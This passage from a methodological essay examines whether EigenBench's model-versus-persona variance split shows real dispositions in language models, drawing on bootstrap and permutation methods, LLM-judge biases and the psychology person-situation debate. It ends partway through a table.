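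The error estimate also depends on what counts as a new run. The University of Toronto notes distinguish repeating the whole experiment, for example on another day, from measuring the same experimental unit several times, which underestimates the true error. Having a judge score the same answers twice reveals only the judge's inconsistency. Collecting new answers to the same questions adds the variation in the model's own writing. Haase and colleagues point out that a single answer may be far from typical for its prompt, so researchers who collect only one can mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt. Using new questions adds the variation between questions, and is the best choice for EigenBench because its scores are meant to describe behaviour across many questions.

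Kishore's simulation shows that repeating runs alone can make ratings look more reliable than they are. Repeated runs with one rating prompt and one model had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When other acceptable prompts and models were counted as sources of error, the coefficient for such a setup was 0.74. Using five runs raised it only to 0.78, while using four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84.

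### Redrawing personas and questions

The bootstrap can give intervals without assuming a normal distribution, but resampling individual verdicts ignores the uncertainty that comes from which personas and questions were chosen. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, finds that in a set of over 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling individual ratings would understate the films' contribution to the uncertainty of an average by a factor of about 56,000.

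Owen's method resamples the rows and columns of a table separately and keeps the data where the drawn rows and columns meet. For EigenBench, one would keep the five models, draw five personas and the questions with replacement, and use every verdict for the drawn personas and questions. One would then refit the trust scores and record the gap between two models, such as Gemini and Grok. Repeating this a thousand times gives an interval for the gap that reflects chance variation in which personas and questions are drawn.

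Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. Owen finds that resampling rows and columns usually makes the intervals a little too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies a bootstrap for tables with more than two factors, such as models, personas and questions.

These results are for large tables, though. With five personas there are only 126 different draws, and the average draw contains 3.4 different personas. The result will be crude, and it cannot represent a kind of persona that the researchers left out. Bootstrapping the gaps between models is also better than bootstrapping the 21% itself, because when some personas appear twice and others not at all, a model's interactions no longer cancel out in its average, which pushes the model's share up.

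### Shuffling the model labels

A permutation test uses the scores themselves instead of an assumed bell curve. It randomly shuffles the model labels within each persona's column, so Gemini's score might go to Grok and Grok's to Claude. Each column keeps the same five scores, so the persona effects don't change. If the model averages are more spread out under the real labels than under nearly all the shuffled ones, the models' relative positions are more consistent across the tested personas than chance would explain.

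The three-by-three table is small enough to check every arrangement. Keeping the neutral column fixed and shuffling the scores within each of the other two gives 36 arrangements. In 8 of them (22%), the model averages are spread at least as widely as in the original, which is fairly close to the 16% from the F test. Shuffling all nine scores across the table would be a mistake because it would mix the persona effects back into the noise, as the 16.7% benchmark does.

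*Measure what Matters* (2025), a study of how models choose between responses to described situations, shuffled persona labels instead. The persona explained about 3.7% of the variance, but chance would produce a share that large only about 0.2% of the time. With enough data, the evidence that a share under 4% isn't due to chance can be much stronger than the evidence for EigenBench's 21%.

A permutation test still depends on how varied the personas are. Five near-copies of the empathetic prompt would produce a very consistent ranking of the models and a tiny p-value, but a blunt persona could still overturn that ranking.

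### Predicting personas that were left out

The most direct test is to predict the scores under one persona from the scores under the others. We can leave out each column of the three-by-three table in turn and correlate the models' averages in the two remaining columns with their scores in the missing one. The correlation is 1.00 for the neutral persona, 0.50 for the warm one and 0.19 for the business one. The model differences therefore carry over well to the neutral persona and hardly at all to the business one, which the single coefficient of 0.67 does not show. Repeating this test with EigenBench's 25 scores would take a few minutes.

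A prediction should also be compared with a simple baseline. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* with seven pairs of small open models, each pair being one model before and after further training. They measured how much changing one persona attribute, such as tolerance for risk, shifted a model's preference between two answers. They then estimated how training had scaled these shifts, using separate multipliers depending on the attribute and the kind of task. They compared this with a baseline that used a single multiplier for everything.

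On 45 new questions, the separate multipliers predicted better than the rival in six of the seven pairs, although the evidence was strong in only two. A pattern of multipliers borrowed from another pair, with only its overall strength adjusted, did worse than the rival in 40 of 42 cases. When the prompts were reworded, newly estimated multipliers predicted better than the old pattern in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often didn't worsen the predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe the effects as "predictable without being portable". They didn't test whether a ranking of models stays the same under a new persona, but their results are a good reason not to infer that it does from success on new questions.

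They also found that the old and new multipliers could look almost identical, with similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, but that subtracting their common average lowered the similarities to between 0.15 and 0.63. Persona scores can mislead in the same way. In the three-by-three table, the warm and business columns have a correlation of zero, but their similarity is 0.95 if one skips the subtraction, because all the scores are positive.

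A new test of EigenBench's hypothesis should use personas written by people who haven't seen the original five. The researchers would publish the expected ranking of the models before scoring them under the new personas. For each new persona, they could compare two sets of predictions, one that gives all five models the same score and one that adds each model's advantage from the old personas. If adding those advantages doesn't reduce the error, the model effect hasn't carried over, even if EigenBench measured it precisely on the original personas.

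## Separating the model's behaviour from the judges' preferences

A model can keep its advantage across any number of new personas because the judges like the way it writes. The same judges score the new personas, so their preference will probably carry over.

Suppose the invented models A and B are in fact equally kind. Judge 1 gives them equal scores. Judge 2 gives every answer from A four extra points because of its style, perhaps its greater length.

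| | Patient teacher | Blunt critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Model B, judge 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Model A, judge 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Model B, judge 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Model A, average | 8 | 4 |
| Model B, average | 6 | 2 |

The averages are the same four scores that gave the model a 20% share of the variance in the first example. A's two-point lead persists across both personas, but it comes entirely from judge 2, who scores A four points higher than the other model. Judge 1 scores the two models equally. This difference between the judges is a *model-by-judge interaction*, and averaging over the judges hides it. If judge 1 shared judge 2's taste, their separate scores wouldn't show a disagreement either.

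Judges could realistically share a preference for longer answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on well-known benchmarks. Whether this preference is a bias depends on the trait being judged, since a longer reply to somebody in trouble may really be kinder.

### Harsh judges and judges who can't tell

A judge who takes two points off every answer doesn't bias comparisons between cells if that judge scores all of them. But if the harsh judge mostly scores model B, B will look less kind than it is. EigenBench largely avoids this problem by using pairwise comparison, since a judge who has to choose between two answers can't mark both down.

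Judges can also hide a model effect. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had the same five models score the answers from 1 to 10. The columns are the judges:

| Answering model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
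| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

The five models would seem almost identical if Qwen were the only judge, but their scores would span 2.7 points if Claude were. Splitting the variation in this table in the same way as for a table of models and personas attributes 43% to the answering model, 35% to the judge and 22% to their interaction (including a little noise).

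### Favouring one's own family

Qwen ties for first place when it scores itself, but the other four judges all put it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference, but a judge that gives every model about 8 would produce the same tie without favouring any of them. Their second test, MindEval, which scores conversations about mental health from 1 to 5, provides a clearer case. Claude scores itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2. In the other judges' scores, the gap ranges from 0.77 points in Claude's favour to 0.18 in GPT-5.2's. Claude probably does lead here, and its own scores exaggerate that lead.

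Measuring favouritism takes some care because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) need no reference judgments because they compare how different judges treat the same model family's answers. They used four families of open models, collected 9,312 verdicts and never let a model judge its own answers.

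The Yi and Qwen judges both favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support against the other families, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the others gave them 54.4%. Looking only at each judge's own verdicts would make the Qwen judge seem badly biased and the Yi judge unbiased. Across the four families, judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. This effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took human verdicts on the same answers into account.

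Hiding the author's name doesn't remove this kind of favouritism. Tokens (words or parts of words) in text from a judge's own model family were roughly twice as predictable to the judge as those in text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, but this is an association, and predictability may not cause the favouritism.

Favouritism also differs between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. For EigenBench, these differences matter more than the average favouritism.

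### When the 25 cells are also the judges

EigenBench's 25 cells are also its judges, so five of the 25 possible judges for any answer run on the model that wrote it. One of those five is the cell that wrote the answer, and the random draw of judges doesn't exclude it.

Suppose all judges agree that model $m$ deserves a share $q_m$ of the trust, except that judges running on $m$ first reserve a fraction $f_m$ for their own model's answers. They divide the rest as everyone else would. Let $t_m$ be the total trust score of the model's five cells. EigenBench's rule that each score is an average weighted by the judges' own scores then gives

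$$t_m=q_m\sum_i t_i(1-f_i)+f_m t_m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_m=\frac{c\,q_m}{1-f_m}$$

where $c$ stands for the sum, which is the same for every model. If all five models favour themselves equally, the factor $1-f_m$ is the same for all of them and the favouritism cancels out completely. A plain average of the judges doesn't have this property, because equal favouritism would pull the models' scores together. So the weighting, which is open to criticism on other grounds, helps here.

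Unequal favouritism doesn't cancel out, but it would have to be large to explain big differences in trust scores. In a field of five equal models, the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found corresponds to an $f$ of about 6% (ignoring ties), which would raise a model's score by about 6% relative to a rival with no favouritism. In the run without personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a trust score of about 0.29, against an average of 0.2. For favouritism alone to produce that score, Gemini's judges would have had to reserve 39% of their trust for Gemini while the other models' judges reserved none for their own. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for differences of that size, although it could still change which of two close models scores higher.

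Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of the problem. They told copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and, as judges, to prefer answers containing it. They added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, while the ordinary personas kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. Five cells that run on one model resemble a much milder version of this setup, with a common style in place of the chosen word.

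### A persona changes the judge too

In EigenBench, GPT 4.1 with a taoist persona prompt both answers questions and judges answers, so the prompt can affect its score twice. Judges with warm personas may rate warm answers especially highly, and if those personas score well, their verdicts also count for more. This probably affects the persona's 79% share more than the model's 21%, but it makes both harder to interpret.

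There is evidence that personas change how a model interprets the criteria. Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku apply the same kindness criteria under the personas of 20 historical figures. The fitted judge lenses lined up from secular to sacred, with Feynman and Lenin towards the secular end and Pope Francis at the sacred end.

The same prompt can also raise one judge's scores and lower another's. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judges, using nine prompting strategies and texts in 27 languages. All four judges scored the same texts, so text quality can't explain the differences between them.

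| Source | Share of the variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% |
| Judge-by-strategy interaction | 5.6% |

The interaction is more than four times as large as the strategy's main effect. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. A Taoist prompt might similarly lead one model to score plain answers higher and another to score them lower.

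Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found much less sensitivity. They gave small models six judging personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and the results of the best judges varied by at most 0.55%. But those judges were deciding whether an answer was correct and were given the reference solution. A judge scoring kindness has no such reference, so its persona could affect the scores more.

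Judges may also ignore the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reversed the meaning of a criterion but kept the conversation and answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. A judge like that might be scoring general quality when asked to score kindness.

EigenBench's judges seem to do better. Chang and colleagues had the same eight models judge one another on kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (a philosophy that values nature for its own sake). Kimi K2 came first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, and Grok 4 did the reverse. That couldn't happen if the judges were scoring only general quality.

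### How well EigenBench's checks hold up

Collecting each comparison in both orders reveals when a judge's choice depends on the order of the answers, an effect that can be large. In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the winner changed in 55.4% of verdicts when the answers swapped places. Counting these contradictory verdicts as ties stops a preference for the first answer from helping any model. It can also turn a real but weak preference into a tie, so it is more likely to hide a model effect than to create one.

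Chang and colleagues also tested whether the ratings depended on which model wrote the criteria. This matters because they developed the kindness constitution with Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the five models in the persona experiment. They had each of the five models write a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles. Across the five versions, the standard deviation of a model's rating was at most 16 Elo points, and no model seemed to gain from its own version. They didn't repeat the test for kindness.

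When Chang and colleagues added two models to the population, which also added judges, the original four models' ratings changed only modestly. Both new models were Claude models, so the test also gives a hint about whether models favour others from their own family. Claude 4 Sonnet's rating rose 13 points when Claude 3.5 Haiku was present, but Haiku's fell 7 points when Sonnet was present. If the two strongly favoured each other, both ratings should have risen.

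The comparison with people is hard to interpret. Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, each judged answers to about 50 questions on the eight kindness criteria. The researchers turned each person's verdicts into a list of trust scores and measured the distance between two lists by adding up the absolute differences. The average distance was 0.3130 between a person and a model, and 0.3133 between two people. The researchers concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another.

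The second figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Excluding those seven zeros raises the figure to about 0.366, so the models were on average somewhat closer to people than people were to one another. Some of this difference is probably noise, because a person's list is based on far fewer verdicts than a model's, and a distance between two people involves two noisy lists.

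It's also doubtful that 0.313, the distance between a typical person's scores and a typical model's, is small. EigenBench's consensus scores for the same eight models are only 0.19 from a list that gives every model the same score. Individual lists are more spread out than a consensus, so the larger distance doesn't prove that people and models disagree about the ranking. A correlation between their scores would be more informative than a distance.

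The people judged the eight models without personas, so even perfect agreement with EigenBench would not show whether the two agree on the 25 cells that produced the 21%. Nobody has compared human verdicts with EigenBench's on those cells.

### A ceiling that more questions can't raise

Anand's study shows how much disagreement among judges can limit a comparison. It covers 42 systems, which are 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and nine judges who scored answers from 0 to 5. The formula extends the generalizability coefficient from personas to questions and judges. With $n_i$ questions and $n_j$ judges, and leaving out some smaller terms, it is

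$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{question}}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}}{n_j}}$$

More questions shrink the middle term of the denominator. They do nothing to the last one, because a judge who likes a system's style will like it on the thousandth question too. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

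$$G_{\max}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}}$$

With all nine judges, the ceilings across four sets of questions were between 0.600 and 0.792, below the usual target of 0.8. Those judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceilings rose to between 0.798 and 0.929, and Anand treats this as the main result.

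The pattern is much the same in Zhu and colleagues' table, where the ceiling is about 0.57 with all five judges and 0.77 without Qwen, which gave everyone about 8. In Anand's data for the same benchmark, MT-Bench, the corresponding figures are 0.60 and 0.80. A reliability figure means little unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

Adding personas has the same limit. In the earlier three-by-three table, the model's variance component was 2/3 and its interaction with personas was 1. Suppose there is also a model-by-judge component of 1/3. With one judge and three personas, the coefficient is 0.50, and adding more personas cannot raise it above 0.67. With three judges, the limit is 0.86.

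EigenBench's pairwise format has a clear advantage here. When Anand had four judges choose between each system's answer and a fixed model's answer, presented in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986. Only 11 systems had complete data, but even the lower end of the 95% interval (0.934) was above every ceiling for rubric scores. Judges apparently agree much more on which of two answers is better than on how many points an answer deserves.

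Less encouragingly, more than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations, and treating the model alone as the object of measurement lowered the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. EigenBench's claim is also about models rather than combinations of model and prompt. Anand doesn't give the corresponding figure for pairwise comparison.

A high ceiling doesn't mean the judges are right, either. If they all favour long answers, they will agree with one another very reliably. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, where 1 means the same ranking.

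### Changing the judges

The cheapest check is to keep the answers and replace the judges. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, did this in a study of how adding a persona changes an answer. Their main judge was a Qwen model that was also one of the models under test. They took 200 pairs of its answers, with and without a persona, and had three judges from other developers score them with the same checklists. These are the changes that each judge attributed to the persona, on a scale from 1 to 5:

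| | Qwen | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency over the conversation | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

The first two effects are positive for every judge, though Claude's scores show hardly any gain in expert depth. The other two change sign between judges, so Ji and colleagues treat them as specific to their main judge. If Qwen had been the only judge, all four would have looked like benefits of the persona.

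A new version of EigenBench's experiment could use the same idea for differences between models. All 25 cells would answer as before, but the judges would have no persona, receive the same instructions and come from other developers. Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which took part in EigenBench's eight-model run, would be obvious candidates. It's better to add judges from new families than more versions of one judge. In Anand's data, open models from different families disagreed roughly twice as much as models from the same family, so judges from one family partly repeat one another. EigenBench's own 25 judges come from only five models.

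With three judges and both answer orders, comparing each cell's answer with one fixed answer, as Anand did, takes 150 verdicts per question. Comparing every pair of answers would be better, but it takes 1,800. The researchers would then average each model's results over the personas, separately for each judge, and split the resulting table into model effects, judge effects and their interaction. If Gemini leads by a similar amount with all three judges, its lead doesn't depend on one judge's taste, but a lead that comes from a single judge should not count as a tendency of Gemini's.

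When even 150 verdicts are too many, the judges can take turns. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the researcher shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in a fixed rotation, so that each judge scores every model equally often. They compared this with other ways of spending five judge calls per question, and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

| How the judges share the work | Wrong top model |
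|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, rotating judges led to the wrong top model in 0.2% of runs, while using a single judge still did so about half the time. EigenBench already draws its judges at random, so rotation would be a small change. Rotation removes the effect of differences between judges, but not of a preference they all share.

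Chang and colleagues could run a rougher check without collecting new verdicts. They could discard every comparison between two different models in which the judge runs on one of them. That would remove about a third of the verdicts if the judges were drawn evenly. They could then refit the scores and see whether the 21% changes.

Only human raters can reveal a preference that all the language-model judges share, and they would need to judge the persona cells themselves. Seven raters may be too few, because in the study of news summaries, human experts disagreed about the systems roughly three to five times as much as language models did, relative to the real differences between systems, and crowd workers disagreed even more. Several people should therefore judge each pair of answers without knowing which model or persona wrote them. They should spend much of their time on pairs in which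 two models play the same persona, because those comparisons test the model effect directly.

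## Deciding whether a model effect is a disposition

If one model still scores higher than another with new personas and new judges, there is a real difference between their answers. The difference could be in kindness, or in something that tends to come with kindness, such as a chatty style.

Whether a model effect counts as a disposition also depends on the definition. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, describes two ways psychologists have used words like "friendly". On the *summary view*, the word labels behaviour already observed and explains nothing. On the *dispositional view*, it refers to a latent tendency that certain situations bring out, and that helps to explain and predict behaviour. A persistent model effect satisfies the summary view almost automatically. When Chang and colleagues write that models have "meaningful dispositions", they seem to intend the stronger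 view, which requires knowing what the models tend to do.

### Six explanations for the same lead

At least six things could put one model ahead of another for kindness under every persona:

| Explanation | A check that would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| The model favours people's interests even when this conflicts with other goals | Use questions where kindness has a cost, and score what the model recommends instead of how it sounds |
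| It writes in a warmer or longer style | Rewrite all the answers in one plain style and at one length, then judge them again |
| It is more capable in general | Compare models of similar ability, and score a trait that ability shouldn't improve |
| It refuses less often | Mark the refusals, then drop those questions for every model and recompute |
| It follows kind personas more fully | Add personas that ask for unkindness |
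| The provider adds hidden instructions or settings | Run models with public weights on one's own computers, or use the same model through two providers |

The rewriting check needs care because an answer's kindness is partly in its wording. If a model's lead disappears after rewriting, the model had a persistent style, which an operator may still want. But it would be wrong to expect that model to make kinder decisions.

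Refusals alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model scores 8 when it answers and 2 when it refuses. If it refuses one question in five, it averages 6.8 and ranks below a model that always answers and scores 7.

EigenBench's design does little to rule out differences in how fully models follow their personas. Let every model have the same default kindness $d$, let $r_p$ be the level that persona $p$ asks for, and let $c_m$ be the fraction of the way that model $m$ moves towards it:

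$$x_{mp}=d+c_m(r_p-d)$$

With a default of 5, a compliant model A ($c=0.8$) and a stubborn model B ($c=0.4$) score as follows:

| | Asks for 9 | Asks for 7 | Asks for 3 | Asks for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Neither model is kinder by default, and across all four personas both average exactly 5. But a researcher who used only the first two personas would find A ahead under both, by 1.2 points on average, because A departs from its default more readily. That is close to the opposite of a tendency that persists across prompts. Three of EigenBench's five prompts ask for kindness or compassion and none asks for unkindness, so some of the 21% could have arisen this way. Comparing the models in the neutral column is a partial check that needs no new data, because differences in compliance can't create a lead without a persona.

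General ability is harder to dismiss than it looks. Four models took part both in EigenBench's kindness run without personas and in its test on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. Here are their GPQA results from a public leaderboard, next to their ratings on three constitutions:

| | GPQA | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 77.5% | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
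| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68.4% | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |

The judges rate the two models that do better at science as kinder and more ecological, but less conservative, so they can't have been rewarding ability on every trait. With only four models, this pattern is just a hint. Ability may also be part of kindness, since it takes some skill to notice that a question about sleep is really about grief.

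Testing for a tendency that resembles a value requires questions that make kindness compete with something else. Chang and colleagues include such questions in AIRiskDilemmas, one of their two alternative question sets. In one dilemma, an AI system must decide whether to correct gamblers' false beliefs about "lucky" slot machines when spreading these beliefs helps isolated elderly players make friends. Across the five models without personas, kindness ratings on these dilemmas have a correlation of 0.76 with the ratings on r/AskReddit. The corresponding correlation for the Open Assistant questions, which are closer to ordinary chat, is 0.44. I count this as mild support for tendencies that carry over between kinds of question. Five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion, since a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant. The judges also still compared written answers,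 so style could account for much of the agreement.

### Lewontin's objection

None of these checks is a calculation on the 25 trust scores. In a 1974 article, written during a debate about how much of human intelligence is inherited, the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why such a calculation would not be enough.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006 reprint) starts with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Genes and environment combine in this second way, and so do a model and its prompt. Researchers get around this by asking instead how much of the *variation* goes with each cause. Lewontin thinks they make this switch "almost without noticing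 it" and then treat the answer as if it were about causes.

What they should study is the *norm of reaction*, the full record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. For models, it would show how each one behaves across the whole range of prompts:

| | Cold prompt | Plain prompt | Warm prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model's share of the variance is zero here. It becomes 33% if a researcher tests only the plain and warm prompts, with A the kinder model, and also 33% with only the cold and plain prompts, but with B kinder. The result changes even though the models have not. Lewontin calls this kind of analysis *local* because it describes one particular mixture of genotypes and environments, which correspond here to models and prompts.

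It also fails to predict what happens after an intervention. Suppose 80% of each model's customers use the plain prompt, 10% use the cold one and 10% use the warm one, and the variance of the scores is 0.9. If all customers switch to the warm prompt, differences between prompts no longer add to the variance, but it still rises to 2.25 because the models differ most under that prompt.

In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. An analysis of variance would count all of this as heritability of "economic success", even though the causal path runs through other people. A model effect can arise in a similar way if training gives the model a certain style and the judges like that style. The calculation attributes a share of the variance to the model whether or not the effect depends on the judges' taste.

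The mixture of prompts matters unless the effects are additive, meaning that the models differ by the same amount under every prompt. Lewontin warns against inferring additivity from a small interaction in a narrow range of environments. By that standard, even a negligible interaction among EigenBench's five polite personas would be weak evidence that the effects are additive for rude ones.

Northcott goes further, arguing that the analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes and proposing a different measure. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the line between effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same difficulty arises here. "Model" covers a bundle of training data, architecture and settings, and a difference between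 two models doesn't show which of these is responsible.

Still, the objection is weaker against a crossed experiment than against a study of human populations. Lewontin points out that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't be tried in many environments. With language models, the researcher can assign every persona to every model, so a difference within a column is an effect of replacing one model with another. Lewontin's argument is therefore a reason against using the 21% as a summary and for publishing the 25 scores behind it.

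### The same argument about people

Psychologists argued over a very similar percentage for two decades. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, whose extraversion was recorded daily in 21 situations, such as how much of the time they talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields. Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed forty years of such findings and argued that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Many colleagues read it as an attack on the idea of personality itself.

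The most popular reply was to average. A correlation of 0.14 between single situations is compatible with very reliable averages, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect. For 21 situations it is

$$\frac{21\times0.14}{1+20\times0.14}=0.77$$

Two sets of 21 comparable situations should thus rank the boys in much the same order, even though a boy's behavior in one situation hardly predicts his behavior in the next. This reasoning underlies the generalizability coefficient and is the best argument for treating a modest model effect as a disposition. Mischel accepts that such averages are useful, but they don't predict particular acts, just as climate doesn't predict the weather on a particular day.

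In 1973, Bowers criticised the opposite view, that behaviour depends mostly on the situation. He granted that situations affect behaviour more than trait theorists had admitted, but argued that situations also depend on the person more than people usually recognise. For example, one guest may enjoy a party that another finds miserable. Similarly, "be efficient and business-focused" may in effect be a different instruction for different models.

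Bowers also compared shares of variance from 11 studies, but this part of the argument has not held up well. Violato (1988) collects the objections in *Interactionism in Psychology and Education*. An anxiety questionnaire had test-retest reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.97, yet differences between people accounted for only 5% of its variance, partly because the situations varied so widely in how threatening they were. When Cartwright, a critic, made the situations more alike, people accounted for more of the variance than situations did. Golding, another critic, noted that differences between people could account for a tiny share of the variance even when people's ranking was perfectly stable. He recommended generalizability coefficients instead.

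Funder (2009) described psychology's person-situation debate as "largely over", and Mischel calls the contest over whether persons or situations explain more variance futile. Comparing the 21% and 79% shares of variance to decide whether models have dispositions would repeat that contest.

### When an interaction counts for the model

A more useful idea from the debate is that a stable pattern of change is also a disposition. By that standard, the invented models D and E had different dispositions despite their identical averages, because D changed much more with its role than E did.

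Interactions of this kind can be large. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, a 2016 review, reports that across 22 samples the interaction between person and situation accounted for 17% of the variance in anxiety, compared with 8% for persons and 7% for situations. The review treats the interaction as a difference between individuals, just like the main effect of person.

Applied to EigenBench, this makes the model's 21% a minimum. If the persona's main effect is 59% and the remaining 20% splits into 15% stable interaction and 5% noise, the model contributes to 36% of the variance. The persona contributes to 74%, and the two figures add up to 110% because both include the interaction. It is better to report the interaction separately than to assign it to either the model or the persona.

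Only the repeatable part of a model effect should count as a disposition. Golding required an interaction to be replicable and follow a meaningful pattern before it could support a theory, and Violato adds that most of the studies described interactions without predicting any. Mischel and Shoda met the first requirement by drawing up two profiles for each child at the summer camp and correlating them. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. All four were significantly above zero, but none was high, and the correlation between a model's two profiles could well be just as modest. To run this test on EigenBench, one would split the questions in half, subtract the persona averages from the scores in each half, and correlate each model's two profiles.

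To predict how a model will behave under new system prompts, researchers need to describe personas by their features. Mischel and Shoda asked children and staff to describe other children, and found that the important features of an encounter were whether it was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. They used these features to define situations, rather than places like the dining hall. A description such as "gets aggressive when an adult warns him" can then predict behaviour in places nobody has observed. "GPT 4.1 is unusually cool as the corporate persona" predicts nothing about other prompts. A more useful description would be "GPT 4.1 becomes cooler than its rivals when a prompt stresses efficiency", which researchers could prove wrong by testing a new prompt about efficiency.

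### Where models are unlike people

Some differences between models and people help the researcher. People choose their situations and, as Mischel and Shoda stress, partly create them, so a friendly person meets friendlier treatment. In a crossed experiment, the researcher assigns the model's persona. The researcher can also start every question from a blank conversation, which is impossible with a child at a camp.

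The most serious mismatch with the human studies is that a persona prompt tells the model to be somebody else, while a situation such as a funeral only changes what behavior is appropriate. A model that is harsh when told to play a blunt critic may be acting well, and we wouldn't call an actor inconsistent for playing a villain and then a saint. On this view, the interesting dispositions are those that show despite the role. Tests that keep the persona and change the situation, say from a polite user to an abusive one, would be closer to the human studies. EigenBench does not include this comparison.

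EigenBench includes only five models, compared with Newcomb's 51 boys, and those models probably learned from much of the same text. Psychologists can also test stability over the course of one person's life. Krahe cites correlations of about 0.70 and above for personality ratings across as much as thirty years. Developers usually replace a model long before then, and whether its successor counts as the same individual is a matter of choice.

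### A disposition that somebody put there

Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing a cause. A separate project on *character training* had fine-tuned (trained further) the small open model Llama 3.1 8b on a "loving" constitution. The method first trains the model to prefer answers that fit the constitution, then trains it on its own reflections about its character. EigenBench compared the fine-tuned model with the original, the original prompted with the same constitution, and three other small models.

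| | Elo rating |
|---|---|
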